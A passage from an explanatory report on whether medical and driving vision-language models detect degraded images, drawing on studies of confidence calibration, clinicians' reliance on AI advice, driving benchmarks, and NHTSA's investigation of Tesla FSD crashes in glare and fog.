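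Cheng and colleagues repeated the test on real photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to look for damage from diabetes. MedGemma flagged 78 of the 100 photographs that ophthalmologists had classed as ungradable. But on poor but readable photographs, its accuracy fell by 41% of its original value, and the share of healthy eyes that it called healthy fell by 77.5%. It may have diagnosed disease in healthy eyes or flagged readable photographs as unreadable, since both count as errors. In a clinic, the first leads to an unnecessary referral and the second to a new photograph. Cheng and colleagues propose a separate image-quality check before diagnosis, like those used to reject photographs in retinal screening.

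### Can any signal decide which cases need a clinician?

Even if models rarely flag poor images in words, a hospital could refer cases to a clinician whenever the model's confidence score is low. Most tests of these scores in medicine use images of ordinary quality, so they show whether a score works at all before degradation makes the task harder.

Stated confidence has been a poor guide to whether a model's answer is correct. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) compares MedGemma-27B with Gemma-3-27B, the general model it is derived from, on images of small patches of stained bowel tissue. Ranking MedGemma's answers by stated confidence was no better than random order on one set of patches and only slightly better on another. Explicitly telling the model to express uncertainty did not fix this. Ranking the answers only by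 the tissue type the model named did better on both sets. This can work if, for example, a model is usually right about fat and often wrong about muscle. Gemma-3's stated confidence was weak but usable, with an error-detection AUROC of 0.70.

More accurate models are not necessarily safer. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) audited six VLMs on brain MRI and found that the most accurate model was also the most overconfident when it was wrong.

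Answer probability can be just as misleading if a clinician reads it as the chance that the answer is right. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma averaged 99.2% confidence on chest X-rays that might show a collapsed lung, but its accuracy was 66.3% and it detected only 38% of the collapsed lungs. Another medical model, Lingshu, was better calibrated, averaging 84.1% confidence with 76.7% accuracy.

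Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found that Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method, reduced calibration error but left AUROC unchanged, because it raises or lowers all confidence scores without changing their order. Adding a signal from a separate hallucination check improved both calibration and AUROC.

In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) compared eight uncertainty scores on 12 models, using 210 questions for each of eight types of medical image. The simplest score, the probability of the chosen option's letter, was among the best at ranking answers for 11 of the 12 models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.49 for Molmo-7B, no better than chance, to 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

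For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the scores worked best on the image types it read most accurately. The model answered 69% of the MRI questions correctly, but only 34% for endoscopy and 32% for tissue slides. On the last two types, no score had an AUROC much above 0.60, and ECE was about 0.40.

As with Ferdous's darkest photographs, a low AUROC is partly unavoidable when a model is close to guessing. The ECE of 0.40 is a more serious problem. With about a third of the answers right, it implies an average confidence of around 0.73, while a well-calibrated model would have averaged about 0.33. Lower accuracy did not always come with lower AUROC, however, and for Molmo-7B's option probability the relationship was reversed.

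Fazla and colleagues also ran a stress test in which they replaced the right answer with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, depending on the model, while average uncertainty rarely rose to match. This is a serious failure, but the image was unchanged and the model had to reject every diagnosis on the list, whereas a noisy scan removes evidence. Fazla and colleagues list low image quality among the problems they did not isolate. On blind people's photographs, by contrast, sampled answers did vary more when the image was poor.

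One of their findings may still help with degraded scans. When they added the "none" option but kept the right answer, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's uncertainty about the original question predicted which of its right answers would turn wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.80. If uncertainty on a clean scan also predicts which answers will change under noise, a hospital could identify those answers in advance. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with altered images.

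### How much work could a model do alone?

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured how many answers a hospital can accept without review, a quantity AUROC does not give. They tested nine confidence scores on five open models. They searched for a score threshold above which the error rate stays below a chosen limit with 95% confidence, much as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, and counted the answers above it.

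The table gives the share of answers that each model could deliver without review at an error limit of 20%. SLAKE contains questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, and PathVQA contains questions about pathology images. "Ready-made" means the best of four scores that had no medical training. "Trained locally" means the better of two scores trained on half of the hospital's labelled questions (1,000 for SLAKE and 2,500 for PathVQA), with the other half used to set the threshold.

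| Model | SLAKE accuracy | SLAKE, ready-made | SLAKE, trained locally | PathVQA accuracy | PathVQA, ready-made | PathVQA, trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72% | 48% | 70% | 44% | 0% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 55% | 65% | 47% | 0% | 31% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65% | 51% | 52% | 45% | 0% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 52% | 5% | 12% | 32% | 0% | 4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 48% | 0% | 0% | 31% | 0% | 3% |

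In the best case, a hospital could accept 700 of 1,000 answers, of which up to about 140 might be wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose the 20% error limit as an illustration, not as an acceptable rate for patients. At a 10% limit, the hospital could accept 27% of the best single model's SLAKE answers. At 5%, the researchers found no valid threshold for any score, model or dataset. These figures come from benchmark questions, so they do not translate directly into a radiologist's workload.

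Simpler ways of setting a threshold often failed. Accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 gave an error rate above 20% in 12 of the 28 combinations of score, model and dataset where it accepted any answers. Choosing a threshold that just met the error limit on labelled questions, without a statistical margin, exceeded the limit on new questions in 53% of cases. With the margin, the limit was exceeded in one of 210 cases.

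Khanmohammadi and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds if the scanner, patients or style of question changes, and the hospital then has to label new examples and start again. Switching to a lower-dose CT protocol would presumably have the same effect.

Their tests with altered images give another reason to doubt that these scores would respond to a bad scan. The models lost 61% of their right answers when given blank images, so they clearly used the pictures. But some answers stayed the same when unrelated photographs replaced the scan, and none of the trained confidence scores was lower for those answers. A simple classifier given only the question and its category also predicted errors on SLAKE better than the best ready-made score, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.70. A score that mostly reflects which questions are easy is unlikely to fall when the image deteriorates.

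### What do clinicians do with a confident wrong reading?

Referring a case to a clinician helps only if the clinician can overrule the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that the researchers had written, but believed they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

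| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct and 30% of the later ones were wrong. A real product may not follow this pattern, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

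Other doctors have been much harder to persuade. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web experiment with dermatologists, participants who were right at first and then saw wrong advice kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases. But when they were wrong and the advice was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases. The advice corrected 139 decisions and made 82 wrong, a small net gain. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) also report both a benefit and a harm in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

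A visible sign of uncertainty might help clinicians tell good AI advice from bad. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a gullet condition), wrong indications from the AI led examiners to change their decision wrongly in 16.4% of cases. The examiners tended to be less confident in those cases, and the AI's output was often unstable. Showing that instability could have warned them, but the study did not test a display of the AI's confidence.

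These experiments tested wrong advice in general, not wrong advice about degraded scans. Degradation could make wrong advice more harmful, because it makes the scan harder for both the clinician and the model to read. It could also make wrong advice less harmful, since a radiologist who sees streaks across a scan has an obvious reason to distrust any firm conclusion. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could give clinicians the same wrong reading with clean and degraded versions of a scan, and add a quality warning for half of them. For now, a system that hands a doubtful case to a clinician should probably withhold its own reading until the clinician has recorded one.

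## Do driving models notice when the camera cannot see?

The driving models tested so far rarely report a camera problem unless the question mentions one. They keep answering when images are damaged, missing or completely black, and their accuracy often stays high because a common or cautious answer is usually right.

In driving research, some VLMs answer questions about a road scene, such as whether the car ahead is turning, and some explain a driving decision in words. A vision-language-action model also plans the car's path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested in *Lost in Fog*, produces a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds, along with a short explanation.

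*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional driving software as having separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. The perception module passes the positions of vehicles and lanes to the next module and does not answer questions. Newer end-to-end systems use a single network to turn sensor data into driving actions. The tests below used recorded scenes. None examined the complete software of a car on sale, such as Tesla's, which has its own way of detecting degraded camera views.

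### Why stable accuracy can be a bad sign

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark DriveBench. It has 1,261 questions about 200 moments from recorded drives. The questions ask what other road users are doing, what they will do next, what the car should do and how it will move. A program applied 15 types of corruption to the images, including darkness, fog, water on the lens, failed cameras and video compression. The researchers tested 12 VLMs, two of them trained for driving, and also replaced the images with black ones.

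A language model graded the answers and explanations from 0 to 100. On planning questions, GPT-4o scored 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 on average with corrupted ones and 73.2 with black ones. On questions about other road users, people's score fell from 47.7 with clean images to 38.3 with corrupted ones. The human and model scores are not directly comparable, because explanations earned points and people only chose an answer. But the drop in people's score shows that the corruptions removed information they needed.

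The multiple-choice questions about other road users give a clearer comparison. Each question has three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. People scored 93.3% with clean images.

| Model | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 55.0% | 34.5% |
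| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The first four models' accuracy stayed stable even with a black image, which contains nothing to see, so they must have been able to reach their scores without the pictures. Stable accuracy under fog alone wouldn't show this, because a model could see well through fog.

The questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the picture, and a model can guess from these how the object is moving. A model can also guess the most common answer. In the dataset that DriveBench takes its questions from, the correct answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own movement is that it goes straight. Xie and colleagues chose a more balanced sample, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" under every corruption. Its score stayed at 50%, which would make sense if "going ahead" was still the correct answer to half the questions in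 the new sample. A model that always gives this answer is wrong whenever a vehicle turns, which is when a driver most needs the right answer.

The models whose accuracy collapsed may have behaved better, because this scoring counts a declined question as an error. Phi-3 scored 17.5%, well below random guessing, but accuracy alone cannot show whether it declined many questions or kept choosing an option that was rarely right.

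Grading open answers can also reward guesses. In one scene with water on the lens, Qwen2-VL listed traffic lights and pedestrians among the important objects, although the degraded images did not show them. The scene did contain a red light and a cyclist, and the answer scored 60 out of 100.

### Confidence under glare, fog and blur

Mammen and colleagues measured confidence, which DriveBench did not, in five newer models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and two driving models, DriveFusionQA-4B and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B. They added glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches on the lens to images from four datasets. The glare turned the middle of the affected area pure white.

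Glare did the most damage on NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of questions about scenes filmed by several cameras. The researchers computed AUROC from an uncertainty score that combines the spread of the model's answer probabilities with how much the relevant parts of the image contribute to the answer. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level and is otherwise an upper limit on average confidence.

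| Model | Accuracy, clean → glare | Error-detection AUROC | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% → 30% | 0.67 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 92% → 93% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38% → 30% | 0.64 → 0.55 | 0.55 → 0.63 | 93% → 93% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45% → 37% | 0.65 → 0.52 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 74% → 78% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35% → 36% | 0.62 → 0.55 | 0.24 → 0.22 | 59% → 58% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50% → 45% | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.19 → 0.22 | 69% → 67% |

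Qwen3.5-9B lost about 13 points of accuracy while its implied confidence stayed above 90%. DriveFusionQA-4B's accuracy rose slightly and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but its uncertainty score became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer who checked only accuracy and ECE would miss this effect of glare.

The other corruptions did less harm on this dataset. The largest fall in accuracy was 6.4 points, for Alpamayo-1.5-10B with patches on the lens.

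On DrivingVQA, which uses single images from French driving-theory tests, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. The uncertainty score was nearly useless even on clean images, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.57 across all conditions. The other two datasets provide little evidence about the effect of corruption. On STRIDE-QA, which asks for distances and directions across consecutive frames, no model exceeded 20% accuracy in any condition. The fourth dataset has only 50 questions, so a single answer changes accuracy by two points.

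These results don't show whether several cameras make a system more or less vulnerable than one, because the datasets differ in their questions as well as their cameras. Asking the same questions with one view and with several would isolate the effect of the number of cameras.

Mammen and colleagues also tried Visual Evidence Augmentation, which uses a model's own attention to find and emphasise the relevant parts of an image, without further training. Alpamayo-1.5-10B gained 6.7 to 7.8 points on DrivingVQA but lost 1.3 to 4.1 on STRIDE-QA, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini in every condition. Alpamayo's gains on DrivingVQA were about as large on clean images as on corrupted ones, so the method seems to help the model use images in general rather than compensate for corruption. Longer replies may explain part of the gain, since the researchers list a limit of 512 tokens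 for the augmented run on this dataset and 128 for the ordinary one. Alpamayo's calibration and AUROC also got worse on DrivingVQA, which means its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

### Changing the weather and withholding the evidence

Another way to test whether a model uses the camera is to change only the weather in a picture. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of daytime photographs from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. It then asked six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters yes-or-no questions such as "Should the driver turn on the headlights?"

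On average, the models changed their answer in 29% of the pairs, ranging from 13% for Moondream 2B to 39% for PaliGemma 3B. The researchers treat a higher rate as better visual grounding, but the rate doesn't show whether the new answers were right. Fog should change the answer to a question about headlights, but not to one about whether a nearby traffic light is present. A better score would credit a changed answer only when the correct answer also changes, and count other changes as errors.

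PaliGemma 3B and SmolVLM 2.2B were both right on 66.7% of the weather questions. PaliGemma did about equally well whether the answer was yes or no, but SmolVLM was right on 86% of the questions whose answer was no and only 44% of those whose answer was yes, so it would miss many warnings. Gangisetty and colleagues also found that all six models scored higher on night scenes than on clear daytime ones, and suggest that the models exploit the fact that precautions such as headlights are usually right at night.

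The researchers also replaced the images with blank ones. In the failures they examined more closely, models often still gave confident driving advice and sometimes refused, with no consistent pattern. The main scoring excludes replies that are neither yes nor no, so a model's reply that it has no picture earns no credit.

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) introduces DriveAnswer, a benchmark that gives models credit for abstaining. Each question appears twice, once with enough camera views and moments in time to answer it and once with essential ones withheld. Five open models answered in 30% to 71% of the cases with missing evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B did particularly badly on questions about motion. It answered 83% of them correctly when it had enough evidence, but for only 1% did it both answer correctly with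 enough evidence and abstain without it.

Training on such pairs cut the share of unsupported answers from 30% to 0.4% for Gemma-4-12B and from 51% to 1.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and both models became more accurate when the evidence was sufficient. But Nguyen and colleagues did not blur or darken any images. A model that has learned to abstain when a view is missing may still answer when all the views are present but one is white with glare.

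### Does asking about the damage help?

In one of two tests, Xie and colleagues named the corruption in the question, for instance by mentioning a snowy day. GPT-4o's accuracy then fell by 4 to 14 points for 14 of the 15 corruptions. Some models began to reply that they could not determine the answer from the damaged image, which again counted as an error.

However, the question mentioned the damage, so this does not prove that the models detected it in the image. A useful control would mention snow in a question about a clear picture. A model that hedged just as often would be reacting to the question's wording.

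When asked to identify the corruption, LLaVA-1.5-7B named the right type in about 70% of the weather and motion-blur cases but only 10% of the transmission errors. The same model family kept answering "going ahead", so recognising damage when asked did not lead it to change its driving answers. Similarly, models tested on the furniture scenes could report that an object was hidden but often still answered questions about it.

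Results are similar in real bad weather. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings made in fog, rain, sleet and snow, and asked models whether each sensor could observe an object fully, partly or not at all. For the camera, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 64% of the time, GPT-5 49% and Alpamayo-1.5 27%. Yet when asked what the car should do, these models chose the cautious option in 92% to nearly 100% of cases. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that models recognise uncertainty. Alpamayo-1.5 makes that doubtful, because it chose caution 99.6% of the time while doing very badly at judging what the sensors could observe. A model that always chose caution would give the same result. The test would be more informative if it included clear scenes in which slowing down was wrong.

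Training can help driving models notice when the camera cannot see, but the choice of training images matters. Yan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images of normal weather. Its accuracy on the sensor questions rose from 42% to 65% in normal weather but fell from 44% to 37% in snow. Further training on bad weather raised its accuracy in snow to 63%. The benefit transferred only weakly to DriveBench, where the trained model beat the original by 0.1 to 2.4 points.

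*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 contest in which teams adapted VLMs to answer driving questions about corrupted images. It concludes that the most stable systems combined examples of reasoning with training data that included corrupted images. The winning team used both and scored 61.0 overall, against 43.5 for an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

On questions about the corruption itself, the unmodified model scored 82% and the winner scored 100%. A team that relied on prompts for the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 99%, while one that trained its model on 15 types of corruption scored 52%. Corruption training was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for recognising damage, although the teams also used different base models. Recognising corruption perfectly also did not guarantee good driving answers. On the final round's multiple-choice perception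 questions, the winner scored 53% and the unmodified model scored 79%.

### What can a planner do with a doubt signal?

A photo app can ask for another picture, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second and has to keep driving. Its planner therefore needs a fast warning and a less drastic response than stopping for every doubtful frame.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested the driving model Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded sequences with added noise, darkness, brightness or fog. Its explanations used phrases such as "since the lane ahead is clear" as confidently with damaged images as with clean ones. However, when damage changed the wording, the planned path differed from the clean-image path by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the wording stayed the same.

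These distances are probably less alarming than they sound. The formula, as written, combines the differences at all 64 points of the path, so 21.8 metres amounts to about 2.7 metres at a typical point. A different path is also not always worse. Under the heaviest noise, the average distance between the model's path and the one the car actually drove rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 metres.

When a changed explanation was used as an alarm for differences above 5 metres, calculated with the same formula, it caught 65% of cases and gave a false alarm in 10% of the others. Under the heaviest noise it caught 63%, with 27% false alarms. A car in fog cannot use this alarm as tested, because it has no clean image for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing explanations from consecutive frames instead, but have not tested this. The model's speed is another obstacle, because it took 8 to 15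 seconds per sample on a data-centre graphics card. A car at 100 km/h would travel 220 to 420 metres in that time. Visual Evidence Augmentation was faster, but still added up to 3 seconds to the model's normal response time.

The delay directly limits how fast a car can safely go. If the camera can see a distance *d*, the car needs *t* seconds to react and it brakes at a rate *a*, it can stop within view only if its speed *v* satisfies

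$$v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d$$

With 50 metres of visibility, braking at 5 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, the highest speed at which a car can stop within the distance it sees is 72 km/h. One more second of computation lowers this limit to 58 km/h. For choosing a safe speed, an estimate of how far the camera can see is more useful than the model's confidence in an answer, because the planner can calculate the limit directly from it.

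False alarms can also be dangerous, since sudden braking endangers the car behind. If a check runs ten times a second and wrongly reports a problem in one good frame out of ten, the planner receives one false alarm per second on average. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every two minutes if errors in successive frames were independent, and would delay a real alarm by only 0.2 seconds. The actual improvement would be smaller, because successive frames look alike and the same error is likely to recur. A planner could ease off the accelerator in response to a brief alarm, and brake firmly or ask the driver to take over only if the alarm persists.

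Waiting until the planned path looks wrong may be too late. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) shows a scene in which one model's planning score fell only from 94 to 86 as the blur radius rose to 5 pixels, but at 6 pixels its planned path left the drivable area. The researchers chose the scene because this model failed in it, so it does not show how common such sudden failures are.

The location of the damage also matters, because glare over the sky may be harmless while a much smaller patch can hide a pedestrian. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) varies where the damage falls relative to the hazard and tests a repair that uses earlier frames from the same camera. Earlier frames can restore a parked car that was visible a moment ago, but they cannot reveal a child who has stepped into the road since.

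A language model that only advises the planner can withhold its advice when its uncertainty is high. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) recommends this for uncertainty about what other road users intend, with the rule "treat uncertainty as abstention, not conflict". The rule is less safe when the uncertainty comes from a camera that cannot see. If the planner depends on the same camera, it will keep driving on the same degraded images, so it still needs a warning when the model withholds its advice.

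## What did the Tesla crashes in poor visibility show?

The crashes showed that a vision system in everyday use can lose its view of the road without warning the driver until just before a crash. US investigators described this failure after reviewing nine crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD). The public evidence does not show how often the warning fails or how many of the crashes an earlier warning would have prevented.

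FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver must supervise and be ready to take over. Unlike the VLMs in the driving benchmarks, it does not answer questions, so it cannot state a confidence or reply that the picture is too dark. Its equivalent of such a statement is the degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras cannot see well enough and alert the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) treated these alerts as a form of confidence report from the start. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) asked Tesla how each warning handles the "conveyed confidence of the system to perform the driving task".

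### The crash on Interstate 17

Just after 5 pm on 27 November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 in Arizona and blocked the left lane. According to the police account reported by KQED, a Toyota 4Runner stopped and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of them, a 71-year-old woman named Johna Story, who died at the scene. The Tesla was using FSD. NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, probably because 5 pm in Arizona is midnight in Universal Time.

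According to the car news site Carscoops, video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead. In *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*, a police spokesman said that police did not charge the driver because the sun had been in the driver's eyes, and that glare had also contributed to the first collision.

The driver is FSD's only backup, and here the same sun dazzled both the driver and the cameras. An alert that only hands over control is of little use then. The alert has to come early enough for the driver to slow down before reaching the glare, or the car has to slow down by itself.

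Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. The case ended in a settlement on undisclosed terms, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, so the court never ruled on how much FSD contributed to Story's death. NHTSA did not report in its published summaries whether the car gave any alert before this crash.

### From four crashes to nine

A standing NHTSA order requires US carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. By October 2024 Tesla had reported four crashes in which a car using FSD had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One was the Arizona crash, and another injured someone. On 17 October NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, which covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) defines the question as whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor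 visibility.

This was a new approach for the agency, whose earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, had focused on whether drivers were paying attention. Krisher (2024), in *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes*, quotes Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a nonprofit, as saying that the agency had earlier put the responsibility on the driver, while the new case was about the system's ability to detect hazards, whether or not the driver was paying attention.

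On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents. It had also redefined the alleged defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The case is now mainly about the warning, which moves some of the burden back to the driver, because a warning prevents a crash only if the driver can respond to it.

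NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, reports as its main finding that in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and also missed the degradation or warned the driver too late. The car therefore did not brake for the vehicle ahead, and the driver had no timely sign that FSD might have missed it.

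NHTSA does not say in how many crashes the alert never came and in how many it came late, which affects what the remedy should be. A detector that never responds to glare needs better training data or another sensor, while one that responds late might only need a lower threshold.

NHTSA has not published the alert times in seconds either, but a rough calculation shows what "too late" means. At 105 km/h, a car covers 29 metres per second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the car needs about 128 metres to stop, so the alert must come at least 4.4 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. With three seconds' notice, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 73 km/h, and with one second's notice, it would hit before the driver began to brake.

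### Why the crash count cannot give a failure rate

Crashes are a biased sample of an alarm's performance, because a working alarm usually prevents the crash. Suppose Teslas drive into blinding glare 10,000 times. In 9,900 cases, the alarm sounds and the driver takes over safely. In the other 100, the alarm fails, and nine of those cases end in a crash. Investigators will find a failed alarm in every crash, although the alarm worked 99% of the time. They could find nine very similar crashes if it had worked only half the time.

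In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of the missing figures. It requested the monthly mileage driven with FSD and the number of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the detector, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. The mileage would not show how often the cars drove in glare or fog, and the detector's results will be informative only if Tesla's test data resemble those conditions.

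The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all FSD crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have caused under-reporting during part of the period. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from reports under the standing order or from the media, and of the other two from Tesla. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a list of consumer complaints attached to the case, is empty. Owners may not know that the cameras were blinded, so the lack of complaints is unsurprising, but it leaves the agency heavily dependent on Tesla's records.

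NHTSA has looked at more incidents than the nine it has counted. It asked Tesla for data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025 and on eight in March 2026, according to the subject lines of Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). The letters do not establish how many of these incidents involved poor visibility, so adding them to the nine would be a mistake.

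### Tesla's update

Tesla reported the Arizona crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, though NHTSA does not say so.

Tesla later estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. The update could have affected a crash without preventing it, for example by producing an alert half a second earlier. The estimate also implies that Tesla saw no likely effect on the other six crashes. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original and updated systems, and in March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

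Outsiders cannot check the estimate. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's first response secret permanently, including its assessment of a field incident and its analysis of how effective FSD is. Tesla argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own technology and that others could use it to "smear" the brand.

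On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described a more fundamental remedy, "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on the method that July, but asked for confidentiality in another *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). If the name means that FSD works from the sensor's raw readings, the method could recover detail that ordinary image processing turns to pure white, but not where the sensor itself has reached its maximum. It also wouldn't do much about fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens. In April 2026, Tesla executives said the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the problem, according to TTNews.

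### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In a letter dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla why, and requested any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond.

Tesla's reasons for removing the chime are not public. One reasonable argument for quieter alerts is that people start to ignore an alarm that often sounds for no reason. The same letter includes questions about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, so false alarms were evidently a concern. But a driver looking at the road or a phone can hear a chime and would miss a silent yellow message on the screen. Removing the chime can therefore make the warning less effective even if the detector is just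 as accurate, and a test of the detector alone would not reveal this.

The change cannot have contributed to Story's death, which happened the year before. NHTSA has not linked it to any of the other crashes.

A company's publicity also shapes what drivers expect of its system. NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked Tesla whether each one implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". He was replying to a post with a video saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to take over in fog if FSD gives no alert. NHTSA notes in its letter that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

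### Would radar have helped?

Until 2021 Teslas had a forward-facing radar as well as cameras. A radar sends out radio waves and measures how long the echo takes to return, so it does not need daylight and sun glare does not affect it. Car radars use wavelengths of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are typically about a hundredth of a millimetre across, which is large enough to scatter visible light but too small to affect waves of that length much.

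Tesla began removing the radar in May 2021 and introduced the degradation detection system as part of the change. "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), Musk argued in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. On this view, when a good sensor and a poor one disagree, the poor one mostly adds doubt about which to believe.

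Whether that is right depends on how the software combines them. Suppose a camera and a radar both estimate the distance to a car ahead, with independent random errors whose standard deviations are $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$. If the software weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, the combined error is

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_c^2+1/\sigma_r^2}}$$

which is always smaller than the error of either sensor alone. The table uses invented figures for a clear day and for glare. The last column shows what happens if the software goes on using the weights that suit a clear day.

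| Conditions | Camera error | Radar error | Combined, correct weights | Combined, clear-day weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 m | 4 m | 0.97 m | 0.97 m |
| Glare | 20 m | 4 m | 3.9 m | 18.8 m |

On the clear day radar adds almost nothing, which is consistent with Musk's experience. It can make the result worse if its errors are not random, for instance if it regularly mistakes a bridge for an obstacle. In glare radar is very valuable, but only if the software detects that the camera has become unreliable. A car with radar therefore still needs degradation detection. Radar can help with that, because a strong echo from a road that looks empty in the camera image is a reason for doubt.

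Musk conceded part of this in private messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed. Fred Lambert, the site's editor, replied that high-definition radars were already available, and Musk did not respond to that point. Krisher notes that nearly all other companies working on autonomous vehicles combine cameras with radar and laser sensors.

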